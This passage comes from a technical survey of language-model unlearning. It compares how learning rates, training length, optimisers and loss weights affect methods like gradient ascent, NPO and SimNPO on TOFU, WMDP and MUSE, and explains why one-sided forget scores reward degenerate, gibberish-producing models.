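Suppose a weight's gradient is 1 for the first 20 steps and 0.1 after that, with a constant rate $\eta$ and AdamW's usual averaging constants of 0.9 and 0.999. At step 60 the update is about $0.19\eta$. Plain gradient descent, scaled to start at $\eta$, would give $0.1\eta$, and sign descent would give $\eta$. In a run as short as a typical TOFU run, AdamW's updates therefore still shrink most of the way with the gradient. By step 1,000 the large early gradients count for much less in the average, and the update has grown back to about $0.68\eta$. This is an idealised case, but it suggests that NPO drifts faster in long AdamW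 runs than the logarithmic rate in its theorem implies.

A retain loss should offset some of this. AdamW rescales the sum of the forget and retain gradients, so it does not scale the forget gradient back up on its own. As the forget gradient shrinks, the retain gradient sets the update direction for more and more weights, and the rescaling then enlarges updates that repair the model. This may be one reason Zhang and colleagues could run NPO for several hundred steps with a large weight on the retain loss.

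In *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained all the weights of a small mathematics model for 50 steps at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$, using GA, NPO with $\beta = 0.5$, or SimNPO. All three methods did about the same damage. Correct answers on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, fell from 188 of 256 to 172 with GA, 168 with NPO and 172 with SimNPO. On competition problems outside the forget set, they fell from 77 of 200 to 56, 54 and 54, respectively.

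NPO did as much harm as GA, though its damage should have levelled off if its gradient had faded as designed. GA lowered the average log-probability per token of the reference solutions by 0.143. A similar fall under NPO would lower the log-probability of a 100-token solution by about 14 and bring NPO's weight on that example below 0.002. An optimiser that scales small gradients back up would explain the harm, but this is a guess because Zhou and colleagues don't name their optimiser.

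NPO still clearly protected the model in *ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with GradDiff and with NPO, adding a KL penalty on retain data to both. After two epochs at $10^{-5}$, perplexity on their utility data had risen from 4.7 to about 12,000 with GradDiff, but only to 77 with NPO. This evidence suggests that a fading loss is safer at a given rate, though the choice of rate still matters.

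### From no effect to collapse

Maharjan and Liu searched five learning rates: $10^{-6}$, $5\times10^{-6}$, $10^{-5}$, $2\times10^{-5}$ and $5\times10^{-5}$. Their forget set had 300 question-answer pairs about Elon Musk, and they saved a checkpoint after each of up to three epochs. Their published results cover three of the five rates for each method. These are the perplexities for two of the methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where a higher value on the forget set means more forgetting and a higher value on the utility data means more damage:

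| Rate | Epoch | GA: forget | GA: utility | NPO + KL: forget | NPO + KL: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.5 | 4.7 | 2.5 | 4.7 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 1 | 2.5 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 4.8 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 3 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| $5\times10^{-6}$ | 1 | 6.2 | 5.9 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| $5\times10^{-6}$ | 2 | $4.8\times10^{10}$ | 58 | 104 | 10 |
| $5\times10^{-6}$ | 3 | $4.5\times10^{18}$ | 187 | 145 | 11 |
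| $10^{-5}$ | 1 | 4,134 | 15 | 71 | 9.7 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 2 | $1.2\times10^{44}$ | $1.9\times10^{10}$ | 9,512 | 77 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 3 | $1.6\times10^{53}$ | $4.9\times10^{19}$ | 6,730 | 82 |

At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, almost nothing happens in three epochs. At $5\times10^{-6}$, GA causes only mild forgetting at one checkpoint, but an epoch later, at the end of the second epoch, its perplexity on the forget answers is far above the roughly 128,000 that uniform guessing would give. If there was a good stopping point, it probably lay between these two checkpoints.

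The table also shows that the peak rate multiplied by the number of epochs is a poor guide. GA's utility perplexity is 58 after two epochs at $5\times10^{-6}$ but 15 after one epoch at $10^{-5}$, although the product is the same. Part of the difference could come from the schedule. With the warm-up and decay described above, two epochs at the lower rate would move the weights 25% more in total than one epoch at the higher rate. The decay would also explain why NPO's scores change so little in the third epoch.

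Qwen3-8B, the other model in the study, degraded much less. Two epochs of GA at $10^{-5}$ left its utility perplexity at 11, compared with billions for Llama. NPO barely affected Qwen3-8B at $10^{-5}$, even with a forget weight of 1.5. At $2\times10^{-5}$, the forget perplexity jumped from 4.3 after one epoch to 2,531 after two. Both models have about eight billion parameters, so model size alone does not predict a safe learning rate.

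Maharjan and Liu set two conditions for keeping a checkpoint. The model had to stop producing the target's name when asked directly about the forget set, and it had to avoid collapse, which they defined as text that decays into repeated punctuation or a utility perplexity of 100 or more. They meant to choose the passing checkpoint with the highest forget perplexity, but in four of six cases they chose a different one. A limit of 100 is loose for models that start at about 5. The GA checkpoint with a utility perplexity of 58 passed, although Maharjan and Liu attribute its forgetting to general destruction of the weights.

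Zhou and colleagues varied the learning rate more finely. They started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers and training reinforces the correct ones. They tried to remove the model's ability to solve three categories of competition problems, which they measured on 150 questions. They compared GA on all weights with MAST, a version that applies GA to only 96 of the model's 112 attention matrices. All runs lasted 50 steps.

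| Rate | All weights: forget set (of 150) | All weights: GSM8K (of 256) | MAST: forget set (of 150) | MAST: GSM8K (of 256) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 188 | 45 | 188 |
| $3\times10^{-6}$ | 42 | 184 | 41 | 188 |
| $5\times10^{-6}$ | 22 | 172 | 37 | 190 |
| $7\times10^{-6}$ | 0 | 13 | 37 | 185 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 0 | 0 | 28 | 182 |
| $1.5\times10^{-5}$ | 0 | 0 | 2 | 58 |

When all weights are trained, the model hardly forgets at one tested rate, forgets but is clearly damaged at the next, and collapses at higher rates. A search that doubled the rate each time could miss every useful value. MAST works over a wider range of rates but also fails abruptly, between $10^{-5}$ and $1.5\times10^{-5}$.

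Small differences in the MAST column mean little. Three runs at $5\times10^{-6}$ with different random seeds left 37, 37 and 41 correct answers, an average of about 38. The 41 at $3\times10^{-6}$ is within that range, so these runs don't show whether the two rates differ. The 28 at $10^{-5}$ is well below that range.

Zhou and colleagues had to choose the rate again for a second small model of similar size, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. GA on all weights cut correct GSM8K answers from 171 to 143 at $5\times10^{-6}$ and to 40 at $8\times10^{-6}$. MAST produced no forgetting at $5\times10^{-6}$. At $8\times10^{-6}$ it reduced correct answers on the forget set from 41 to 32 without lowering the GSM8K score, but correct answers on the other competition problems fell from 74 to 57 of 200.

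Choi and colleagues found the same pattern when they used GradDiff to unlearn TOFU's 5% forget set from a three-billion-parameter Llama model. The model failed to forget at low learning rates, and high rates destroyed its performance on the retain set. With AdamW, the training loss fell to large negative values as soon as the learning rate was outside a narrow range.

Utility can seem to recover at extreme learning rates. In Choi and colleagues' runs with SOAP, an optimiser that updates each weight matrix as a unit, utility fell as the rate rose, then improved slightly at the top of the range. The model had started to repeat "I don't know", which the gibberish classifier in the utility score penalises only weakly. Anyone tuning the rate on utility alone could mistake this rise for a second workable range. The published breakdown covers only SOAP, so it does not show whether AdamW runs behave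 the same way.

### More epochs or a higher rate

The largest grid here comes from *EvoMU* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2026), which mainly uses a language model to write and revise unlearning losses but also includes 48 configurations of SimNPO as a tuned baseline. These runs trained LoRA adapters on a one-billion-parameter Llama model to remove 10% of the TOFU authors, with three learning rates and either five or ten epochs. The rows below all use a $\beta$ of 3.5 and the same loss weights. The forget column is the average probability the model gives to the answers it should forget, so lower means more forgetting.

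| Rate | Epochs | Forget-answer probability | Retain ROUGE-L | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Retain model | – | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 5 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 10 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| $2\times10^{-5}$ | 5 | 0.12 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| $2\times10^{-5}$ | 10 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| $5\times10^{-5}$ | 5 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
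| $5\times10^{-5}$ | 10 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Ten epochs of training gave better results than five in all 24 pairs of runs that differ only in length, with lower forget-answer probability and higher retain ROUGE-L. A likely reason is that the gradient from the SimNPO loss shrinks during training while the retain loss continues to repair the model.

Raising the learning rate increased forgetting more than adding epochs did. Five epochs at $2\times10^{-5}$ and ten at $10^{-5}$ have the same product of rate and length, but the higher rate led to more forgetting in all eight matched comparisons. At $5\times10^{-5}$, the extra forgetting came with a lower retain ROUGE-L, between 0.55 and 0.69 compared with 0.71 to 0.83 at the lower rates. The sum of the rates is therefore only a first estimate when a retain loss is active, because the order and size of the steps also matter. Model utility would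 not have revealed most of these differences, since it stayed between 0.55 and 0.60 across the whole grid. None of these metrics measures whether the text is fluent.

Training for more epochs does not always help. Batorski and Swoboda normally let the language model choose the number of epochs along with each loss. When they fixed the number at ten on the 5% TOFU set, the best loss they found gave a retain ROUGE-L of 0.66, compared with 0.90 when the model chose. Extraction strength on the forget set was the same. They conclude that ten epochs was too long, but the two searches also ended with different losses, so length may not account for the whole gap.

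### What shifts the usable range

Choi and colleagues searched the learning rate separately for each combination of loss, model and forget set. Their grid had nine values from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-4}$, and they judged each run by a combined score for forgetting, privacy and utility. These are the best peak rates for ten-epoch runs with AdamW:

| Loss and model | 1% forget set | 5% forget set | 10% forget set |
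|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff, 1B | $2\times10^{-5}$ | $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-5}$ |
| GradDiff, 3B | $2\times10^{-5}$ | $10^{-5}$ | $5\times10^{-6}$ |
| NPO, 1B | $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-5}$ | $3\times10^{-5}$ |
| NPO, 3B | $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-5}$ | $2\times10^{-5}$ |
| RMU, 1B | $3\times10^{-5}$ | $2\times10^{-5}$ | $10^{-5}$ |
| RMU, 3B | $2\times10^{-5}$ | $2\times10^{-5}$ | $10^{-5}$ |

On the 1B model, ten epochs take about 13, 63 and 125 steps for the three forget sets. The best learning rate for GradDiff and RMU falls as the steps increase, as the rate-times-steps account predicts, but much less than proportionally. From the smallest set to the largest, the number of steps on the 1B model grows about tenfold, while GradDiff's best rate halves and RMU's falls to a third.

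NPO, by contrast, does best at a higher learning rate on the largest set. Choi and colleagues attribute NPO's weak results on the 5% set to slow convergence. That can't be the full explanation, because the higher rates in the grid scored worse. The 1B model also had lower utility on the 5% set (0.48) than on the 10% set (0.59), which slow convergence alone should not cause.

The coarse grid probably affected one result. For GradDiff on the 3B model with the 10% set, the best rate, $5\times10^{-6}$, left most of the forget content in place. The next rate in the grid, $10^{-5}$, must have scored lower, so a better value may lie between them. Choi and colleagues tried intermediate rates for this loss and model, but only on the 5% set.

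**Model size.** The 3B model's best rates are equal to or lower than the 1B model's in every column. This is only weak evidence that larger models need lower rates, because the 3B runs also used half the batch size and so took twice as many steps.

**The loss settings.** The SimNPO grid also varied $\beta$, the margin and a weight that Batorski and Swoboda describe as the retain weight. Doubling this weight from 0.125 to 0.25 increased forgetting in all 24 matched pairs, whereas a larger retain weight should reduce it. Choi and colleagues list 0.125 as the weight on SimNPO's forget loss, and the results fit that reading. At $2\times10^{-5}$ with ten epochs, $\beta = 3.5$ and no margin, the doubling lowered the forget-answer probability from 0.65 to 0.44 and retain ROUGE-L only from 0.82 to 0.81. Changing $\beta$ from 3.5 to 4.5 had a much smaller effect. At the two higher learning rates it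 slightly reduced forgetting, as expected if a larger $\beta$ makes the push to forget fade sooner.

A retain loss strong enough to prevent damage can also prevent forgetting. When Zhou and colleagues added one to gradient ascent, at a strength that preserved GSM8K performance, correct answers on the forget set fell only from 45 to 44. After raising the retain weight, it is worth searching again at higher learning rates, since the old rate may now cause too little forgetting.

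**The optimiser.** The same learning rate has different effects with different optimisers. For GradDiff, SOAP's best rate was $2\times10^{-5}$ for both models and all three forget sets, while AdamW's ranged from $5\times10^{-6}$ to $2\times10^{-5}$. SOAP also kept at least 90% of its best score over a much wider range of rates than AdamW did. On the 3B model with the 5% set, SOAP's best utility was 0.55 and AdamW's was 0.36, with similar forgetting. Choi and colleagues propose this kind of optimiser for unlearning, so an independent replication would be valuable.

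**The weights being trained.** MAST withstood learning rates that ruined the fully trained model, partly because it changes the model less. At $5\times10^{-6}$, the total weight change was 0.747 with all weights trained and 0.211 with MAST, a ratio of 3.5. MAST trains roughly a tenth of the model's weights. If every trained weight moves equally far, the total change grows with the square root of the number of trained weights, which predicts a ratio of about 3.2. The choice of matrices also matters. At the same rate, training the 64 lowest-ranked matrices left 44 of the 45 correct answers on the forget set, even though 48 of those matrices were also among the 96 selected for MAST.

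### Separate step sizes and automatic rates

A single learning rate controls both forgetting and repair. With plain gradient descent, the two can have step sizes of their own:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\eta_f\,g_F-\eta_r\,g_R$$

Here $g_F$ and $g_R$ are the gradients of the ordinary training loss on the forget and retain sets. Making $\eta_f$ smaller than $\eta_r$ slows the forgetting and gives the retain updates more time to compensate. A forget weight of 0.125 does this within a single loss by making the forget step an eighth as large. Under AdamW, the weight mainly changes the direction of the update, so separate rates would work as intended only with a separate optimiser for each set. The forget step can also be too small, since the larger weight in the SimNPO grid often gave much more forgetting with almost no harm to performance on the retain set.

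Jin, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning as multi-task optimization*, set the two step sizes automatically. Their method, NGDiff, divides each gradient by its own length before combining them:

$$g=\frac{g_R}{\|g_R\|}-\frac{g_F}{\|g_F\|}, \qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,g$$

This amounts to $\eta_r=\eta/\|g_R\|$ and $\eta_f=\eta/\|g_F\|$, so a very large forget gradient gets a correspondingly small step size. The combined direction also has a useful property. If $\phi$ is the angle between the two gradients, then

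$$g_R^{\top}g=\|g_R\|(1-\cos\phi)\ge 0, \qquad g_F^{\top}g=-\|g_F\|(1-\cos\phi)\le 0$$

A small enough step both lowers the retain loss and raises the forget loss, unless the two gradients point in exactly the same direction.

How small the step must be depends on how sharply the retain loss curves. Jin and colleagues adapt a method called GeN, which approximates the loss along the direction $g$ by a parabola and moves to its lowest point:

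$$\eta^*=\frac{g_R^{\top}g}{g^{\top}H_R\,g}$$

The matrix $H_R$ contains the second derivatives of the retain loss and is far too large to compute. GeN avoids it by measuring the retain loss at three points: at the current weights ($L_0$), one trial step forward ($L_-$) and one trial step backward ($L_+$). Fitting a parabola through them gives

$$\eta^*=\eta\;\frac{L_+-L_-}{2\,(L_++L_--2L_0)}$$

Suppose the retain loss is 0.500 now, 0.492 one step forward and 0.516 one step backward. The fraction is $0.024/0.016 = 1.5$, so the rate rises by half. The two extra measurements need only forward passes, and Jin and colleagues repeat them every ten steps, so they add little compute. Within the parabola approximation, any rate below $2\eta^*$ still lowers the retain loss.

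On TOFU with Llama-2-7B, they report 40% higher model utility than existing methods at comparable forgetting. They also checked the approximation on the smaller Phi-1.5, where parabolas fitted the measured losses well at most steps. When the parabola opens downward and so has no minimum, they suggest leaving the learning rate unchanged.

The automatic rate responds only to the retain loss, so it does not indicate when forgetting is complete. Because the forget gradient is divided by its length, it does not fade during training, and the push on the forget set stays at full strength until the rate falls. The guarantee applies only to the plain update shown above. Passing $g$ through AdamW would rescale each weight's update separately and could turn the step in a direction that raises the retain loss. Someone who uses NGDiff still has to choose the training length and check the text the model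 writes.

### A search procedure

The order of the steps below comes from common practice, because none of these sweeps compared whole search procedures. But evidence supports some of the individual choices.

1. Fix everything except the rate and the length. This includes the loss weights, the optimiser, the trainable weights, the batch size and the schedule, because changing any of them can move the usable range. Calculate the number of steps per epoch, and evaluate the original model with the same scores and sample prompts that will judge the unlearned ones.

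2. Find both ends of the range. With AdamW, short runs at $10^{-6}$, $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$ are a reasonable start, because they span the grid Choi and colleagues used. At the low end the forget score should barely move. At the high end the model should produce degenerate text or lose its utility. If either end is missing, the search has to go further out. A complete lack of change can also be a rounding problem. Programs that store the weights only in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, can lose small updates: near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so adding 0.00001 changes nothing. Keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights avoids this.

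3. Fill the gap with rates at equal ratios, each about twice the one before. Logarithmic spacing is standard practice and makes sense when the right order of magnitude is unknown. Close to collapse the ratio should be smaller, around 1.2 to 1.4. The results of Zhou and colleagues support this directly, since their fully trained model went from partial forgetting to collapse when the rate rose by a factor of 1.4.

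4. Save checkpoints every few steps instead of once per epoch. The evidence for this is strong: GA's forget perplexity on Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 6 to tens of billions between two consecutive epoch checkpoints. Dense saving also makes a separate search over shorter lengths mostly unnecessary, because one long run passes through all of them. For this purpose a constant rate after warm-up is easier to interpret. With a decaying rate, a checkpoint halfway through a long run has had larger recent steps than the end of a run half as long, so the two models can differ.

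5. Look for the stretch of steps where the forget score has improved and the text is still sound, then try two or three more rates around the best run. If the final run will use a decaying schedule, train it at the chosen length and evaluate it again, since changing the schedule changes the result.

6. Repeat the leading settings with at least three random seeds. In the MAST runs, the spread between seeds was as large as the difference between two neighbouring learning rates. If two settings differ by no more than that, the lower rate or the shorter run is the safer choice, because it is further from collapse. That preference rests on judgement, and the SimNPO results are a reminder that with a fading loss and a retain term, the longer run can be the better one.

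For a 5% TOFU forget set on a 1B model, the search might take three runs to find the ends of the range, three to fill the gap between them, three to refine, and four to repeat the best two settings with two more seeds each. Those thirteen runs of about 63 steps each come to roughly 800 steps. Evaluating the saved checkpoints may well take longer than the training, so it makes sense to score all of them with a few quick measures and generate full sets of replies only near the edges of the usable range.

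## Why choosing by forget score alone picks degenerate models

Most forget scores measure how much of the forgotten answer still appears in the model's replies, so a fluent wrong answer scores well, and so does degenerate text such as "running running running". Damage builds up during training, so the checkpoint with the best forget score tends to come late, and the best-scoring configuration tends to have a high learning rate or a strong push to forget. Text quality is usually worst under the same conditions.

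### An invented run

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher has 100 forget prompts, and the original model reproduces the target answer for 80 of them. The researcher saves a checkpoint every 50 steps and sorts its replies into usable text that contains the target, usable text that doesn't, and degraded text. The forget score is the fraction of those 80 answers that the model no longer reproduces in usable text.

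| Step | Usable, with target | Usable, without target | Degraded | Forget score | Utility relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 | 39 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 24 | 70 | 6 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| 150 | 8 | 62 | 30 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 200 | 1 | 24 | 75 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 250 | 0 | 2 | 98 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

Choosing by forget score alone selects step 250, where only two of the 100 replies are usable. Step 100 has the most usable replies without the target, but its score is only 0.70. Between steps 150 and 200, the score rises by 0.09 because seven fewer replies contain the target answer. Over the same steps, the number of degraded replies rises by 45, and the number of usable replies without the target falls by 38.

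If $a$ is the number of usable replies that still contain the target, the score is

$$F = 1 - \frac{a}{80}$$

The formula for $F$ does not include the number of degraded replies. $F$ rises by the same amount whether a leaked answer is replaced with a fluent wrong one or with gibberish, and it does not change when a fluent wrong answer turns into gibberish. Unless forgotten answers come back, $F$ never falls during a run, so the last checkpoint has the highest score or ties for it.

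Utility falls late in this example because it is measured on prompts outside the forget set. Requiring at least 90% of the original utility would only move the choice to step 200, where three quarters of the replies to forget-set prompts are degraded.

### Scores that damage can only improve

A forget score is one-sided if a lower value always counts as better forgetting. ROUGE, extraction strength, answer probability and accuracy can all be used this way. Damage to the model then improves the score or leaves it unchanged. A two-sided score compares the unlearned model with one trained without the forget set and is best when the two match. It can get worse again after a collapse, because the collapsed model no longer behaves like the comparison model.

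When a lower ROUGE score on the forget questions counts as better forgetting, gibberish scores better than good text. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, retrained Llama-2-7B without 10% of the TOFU authors. The retrained model, which is the ideal that unlearning aims for, had a ROUGE-L of 0.38 on the forget questions because even its wrong answers share wording with the right ones. GA's ruined model scored 0.000, so ranking by ROUGE would put it far above the ideal one.

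Likelihood has the same weakness. Lu and colleagues had the original model score three replies to a forget question about which of a novelist's books shows the influence of his father's work as a radiologist. Its own answer had a log-likelihood of −0.007. The retrained model's reply, which names an invented book, had −1.00, and the word "keen" repeated over and over had −1.50, so minimising likelihood would select the repeated word. They also found that the retrained model's log-likelihood for the true answers varies widely between questions, so no single low value is the right target for all of them.

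Capping a one-sided score at the retrained model's level removes the reward for exceeding that level but adds no penalty for doing so. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) uses such a score for its method CLReg, which pushes internal representations of forget examples away from those of retain examples. The score measures how far the model has moved from the original model's value towards the retrained model's on each raw measure, caps each result at 1, and takes their harmonic mean.

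In *RA²* (Ling, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), four of the eleven models got a perfect forget score of 1.0 on the books half of the MUSE benchmark. When asked to continue passages from the books, all four had a ROUGE below 0.006, while the model retrained without the books scored 0.14. Almost any English continuation shares words like "the" and "and" with the real one, so a score this close to zero suggests blank, repetitive or garbled text. Confirming this would require reading the replies.

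### Accuracy at and below chance

On four-choice questions, lower accuracy counts as better forgetting until it reaches the chance level of 25%. Ling and colleagues tested variants of their method, RA², which steers the model's representations of hazardous text towards nearby representations of harmless text. The default version lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity questions to 29.3%, with MMLU at 56.6%. Removing the retain loss lowered biosecurity accuracy further, to 24.0%, but also lowered MMLU to 26.8%. In their main comparison of six methods on Zephyr-7B, a method called JensUn had the lowest biosecurity accuracy, 25.5%, and its MMLU accuracy was 24.0%. In both cases, the model with the lowest biosecurity accuracy scored close to chance on MMLU, which means it could no longer answer ordinary exam questions.

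An accuracy far below 25% would mean that the model still had the knowledge, because it would have to identify the right answer to avoid it so consistently. Measuring the distance from 25% in either direction would catch this. None of these results is that low. With about 1,200 biosecurity questions, pure guessing has a standard deviation of about 1.25 percentage points, so 24.0% is indistinguishable from chance.

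The distance from 25% doesn't detect collapse either, because a broken model that answers "B" to every question scores about 25%, and so does a working model that can't identify the right answer.

### What comparison with a retrained model catches and misses

A model can do well on one-sided measures and still do badly on TOFU's forget quality. Tang and Khanna compared eleven models unlearned from Llama-3.1-8B. RMU came first on all three one-sided measures, with the lowest extraction strength (0.03), answer probability (0.003) and ROUGE (0.04), but last on forget quality, with a p-value of about $6\times10^{-15}$. Similarly, GA's forget quality rises briefly and then falls as the run continues.

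A two-sided score can still look good by accident. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, forget ROUGE was 0.91 for the original model, 0.38 for the retrained one and 0.00 after GA. Any run that falls gradually from 0.91 to 0.00 passes 0.38 on the way, whatever its replies look like at that point. For instance, a model that repeated 42% of the answers almost word for word, at a ROUGE of 0.9, and wrote gibberish for the other 58% would average 0.38. This would match the retrained model's average even though none of the replies was acceptable.

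Comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one can also miss gibberish if the metric ignores the text the model generates. TOFU's truth ratio does, because it uses only answer probabilities. Lu and colleagues report a mean truth ratio of 0.669 for the retrained model, 0.739 for GA and 0.564 for their own method, DareU. They count higher as better, which ranks GA above the retrained model, the ideal. GA also beats DareU on closeness to the retrained model (0.07 away, against 0.105), although every one of GA's replies was gibberish and very few of DareU's were. TOFU's forget quality compares the whole distribution of truth ratios, which makes an accidental match less likely, but it uses the same probabilities and also ignores the text.

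WMDP has no retrained model, so Tang and Khanna use chance accuracy instead. They note that a retrained model would probably score somewhat higher than chance.

### Gibberish rates across methods

Lu and colleagues counted the gibberish replies to the 400 forget questions. DareU uses reinforcement learning to train a model to give replies that a classifier cannot trace to the owners of the forget data. SCRUB pushes the model's predictions on forget data away from the original model's. SCRN uses information about the curvature of the loss. The table lists the methods from lowest to highest forget ROUGE.

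| Method | Forget ROUGE-L | Gibberish replies |
|---|---|---|
| GA | 0.000 | 100% |
| Training to say "I don't know" | 0.028 | 0% |
| SCRUB | 0.268 | 45% |
| NPO | 0.286 | 24% |
| SCRN | 0.292 | 11% |
| Retrained model | 0.381 | 0% |
| DareU | 0.407 | 4% |
| GradDiff | 0.419 | 0% |
| More training on retain data only | 0.772 | 0% |

Except for the retrained model and the model trained to say "I don't know", models with a higher ROUGE never have a higher gibberish rate. The "I don't know" model writes clean text and still gets a very low ROUGE, so a low score doesn't prove collapse, but it is a reason to read the replies.

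The exact percentages deserve some caution. Lu and colleagues give an example of gibberish from each of four methods but don't say alongside the results how they detected it. The examples vary widely in severity, from a string of stray letters and punctuation (SCRUB) to a readable list of book titles that keeps repeating the same few words (DareU). Lu and colleagues also report a spread of 0.00 for every rate. With 400 questions, 4.08% would be 16.3 replies, so the figure is probably an average over several runs, and runs of such unstable methods are very unlikely to have agreed exactly.

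Training settings also differed, with NPO and SCRUB running for three epochs and GA and GradDiff for only one. GA and GradDiff used the same learning rate, so the gap between their gibberish rates (100% and 0%) probably comes from GradDiff's retain loss. GradDiff avoided gibberish but still damaged the model, lowering ROUGE on the retain set to 0.60, compared with 0.92 for the retrained model.

### Forget scores near the ceiling

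Bushipaka, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, study how to pick the examples for the forget and retain sets. They call their forget score forget quality, but it is one-sided and unrelated to TOFU's:

$$\text{FQ} = 1 - \text{HM}(\text{ROUGE-L},\ \text{answer probability})$$

HM is the harmonic mean, so a ROUGE of 0.3 and an answer probability of 0.001 give a score of 0.998. Nearly every model in the study scores above 0.93, so the score does little to distinguish good unlearning from bad.

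A separate language model graded the replies from 1 to 10 for coherence. GradDiff's forget score was 0.99 or 1.00 in all twelve combinations of model, data and selection method, but the coherence of its forget replies was only 1.00 to 1.14. SimNPO's forget score was slightly lower, from 0.93 to 0.97, with coherence between 5.2 and 9.4. Choosing the unlearning method by forget score would therefore favour GradDiff, even though its forget replies were much less coherent.

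The most informative comparison uses NPO on Llama-3.1-8B with biosecurity questions and varies only the choice of training examples. The embedding method picks forget examples by text similarity, while RASLIK and GRACE use gradients. In the leakage column, a higher grade means less of the answer leaked.

| Selection method | Forget score | Model utility | Coherence, forget prompts | Leakage grade, forget prompts | Coherence, other prompts |
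|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.99 | 0.59 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 8.7 |
| RASLIK | 0.99 | 0.39 | 1.6 | 9.9 | 6.5 |
| GRACE | 0.97 | 0.51 | 9.2 | 6.9 | 8.8 |

The embedding model beats the GRACE model on forget score and utility, so a rule that combined both scores would also select it. But its replies to the forget prompts are close to unreadable, while nearly all of the GRACE model's are coherent. However, the leakage grades show that the GRACE model gives away more of the answers. Its lower forget score therefore partly reflects incomplete forgetting, and neither model is clearly the better choice.

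### The best score and the clearest text

Tang and Khanna provide the most direct evidence, because they changed one setting and measured both the score and the text. They added CLReg to SimNPO on a three-billion-parameter Llama model and varied $\lambda$, which in their paper is the weight of the CLReg term, not the retain weight. Their overall score is the harmonic mean of their forget score and model utility.

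| Strength $\lambda$ | Overall score | Probability that the text is clean | Share of the most common 4-gram | Recovery after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.688 | 0.87 | 0.06 | 0.310 |
| 0.3 | 0.766 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.212 |
| 0.5 | 0.781 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.220 |
| 1.0 | 0.785 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.241 |
| 2.0 | 0.780 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.251 |

A gibberish classifier estimated the probability that a reply is clean. The next column shows the share of a reply taken up by its most common four-token sequence. A reply of about 21 tokens with no repetition would score 0.06, so the runs without CLReg had almost no repetition. At a CLReg strength of 1.0, one four-token sequence makes up nearly half of the average reply.

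The overall score is highest at strength 1.0, but the text is cleanest at 0.3. The scores at 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0 differ by less than those of three runs at 1.0 with different random seeds, which scored 0.785, 0.791 and 0.795. Which of the three strengths scores highest is therefore effectively random, while the text gets steadily worse as strength increases. Including utility in the score doesn't help, just as it didn't at extreme learning rates, where utility seemed to recover.

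Tang and Khanna acknowledge that their forget score does not measure whether the text is usable. They argue that the gains at 1.0 are still real because privacy leakage and resistance to relearning also improve, and incoherent text would not improve either.

Lu and colleagues tested relearning by fine-tuning each unlearned model on 40 of the 400 forget examples for 64 steps and tracking how quickly the forgotten answers came back, where lower recovery is better. The GA model, which wrote only gibberish, relearned the forget set rapidly, so incoherence alone does not seem to protect against relearning. This part of the reply makes a convincing case for CLReg over plain SimNPO, but it doesn't support choosing 1.0 over 0.3, since recovery was already lowest at 0.3.

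The privacy argument is weaker. PrivLeak compares how well an outsider can detect the forget data in the unlearned model and in the retrained one. Zero is ideal, and positive values mean the run has pushed forgetting too far. CLReg moved PrivLeak from −62 to −4 on the three-billion-parameter model, but from −49 to +55 on the eight-billion-parameter one. Forgetting too aggressively can move PrivLeak through zero to positive values, so a model with a value near zero can still produce degraded text.

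They recommend a strength of 0.2 to 0.3 when coherent replies matter more than deep forgetting. They keep 1.0 as the default partly because 0.3 failed when they removed news articles in four successive requests. At 0.3, knowledge of the retained articles fell from 0.47 after the first request to 0.10 after the third, while at 1.0 it was still 0.41 after the fourth.

### Whether incoherent forget answers matter

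Some researchers would accept garbled answers about hazardous knowledge. Someone who asks how to make a pathogen spread more easily learns as little from gibberish as from a refusal, and a fluent wrong answer may mislead a legitimate researcher. Li and colleagues, who introduced both RMU and WMDP, judge RMU by WMDP accuracy, MMLU and MT-Bench. None of these scores gets worse when only the replies to hazardous questions are garbled.

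The damage can stay mostly within the forget set. In the NPO comparison above, the embedding model's coherence was 2.0 on forget prompts and 8.7 on other prompts. Tang and Khanna tested their model at a strength of 1.0 on 13 measures of general ability, including mathematics, programming and following instructions. No score fell by more than 0.037 compared with plain SimNPO, and every difference with a reported standard error was at most 1.2 standard errors.

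Bushipaka and colleagues asked three language models to grade how well a reply departs from the original answer. The models' agreement was 0.45, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, which was the lowest for any of the study's six criteria. Some judges gave meaningless repetition a high grade because it reveals nothing, while others gave it a low grade because they did not consider it a valid departure from the answer.

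The case for accepting gibberish is much weaker for privacy and copyright, where the aim is to match a retrained model. The one that Lu and colleagues trained produced no gibberish. They also worry that a standard refusal shows which data owners asked for removal, and gibberish that appears only on certain topics would give the same clue.

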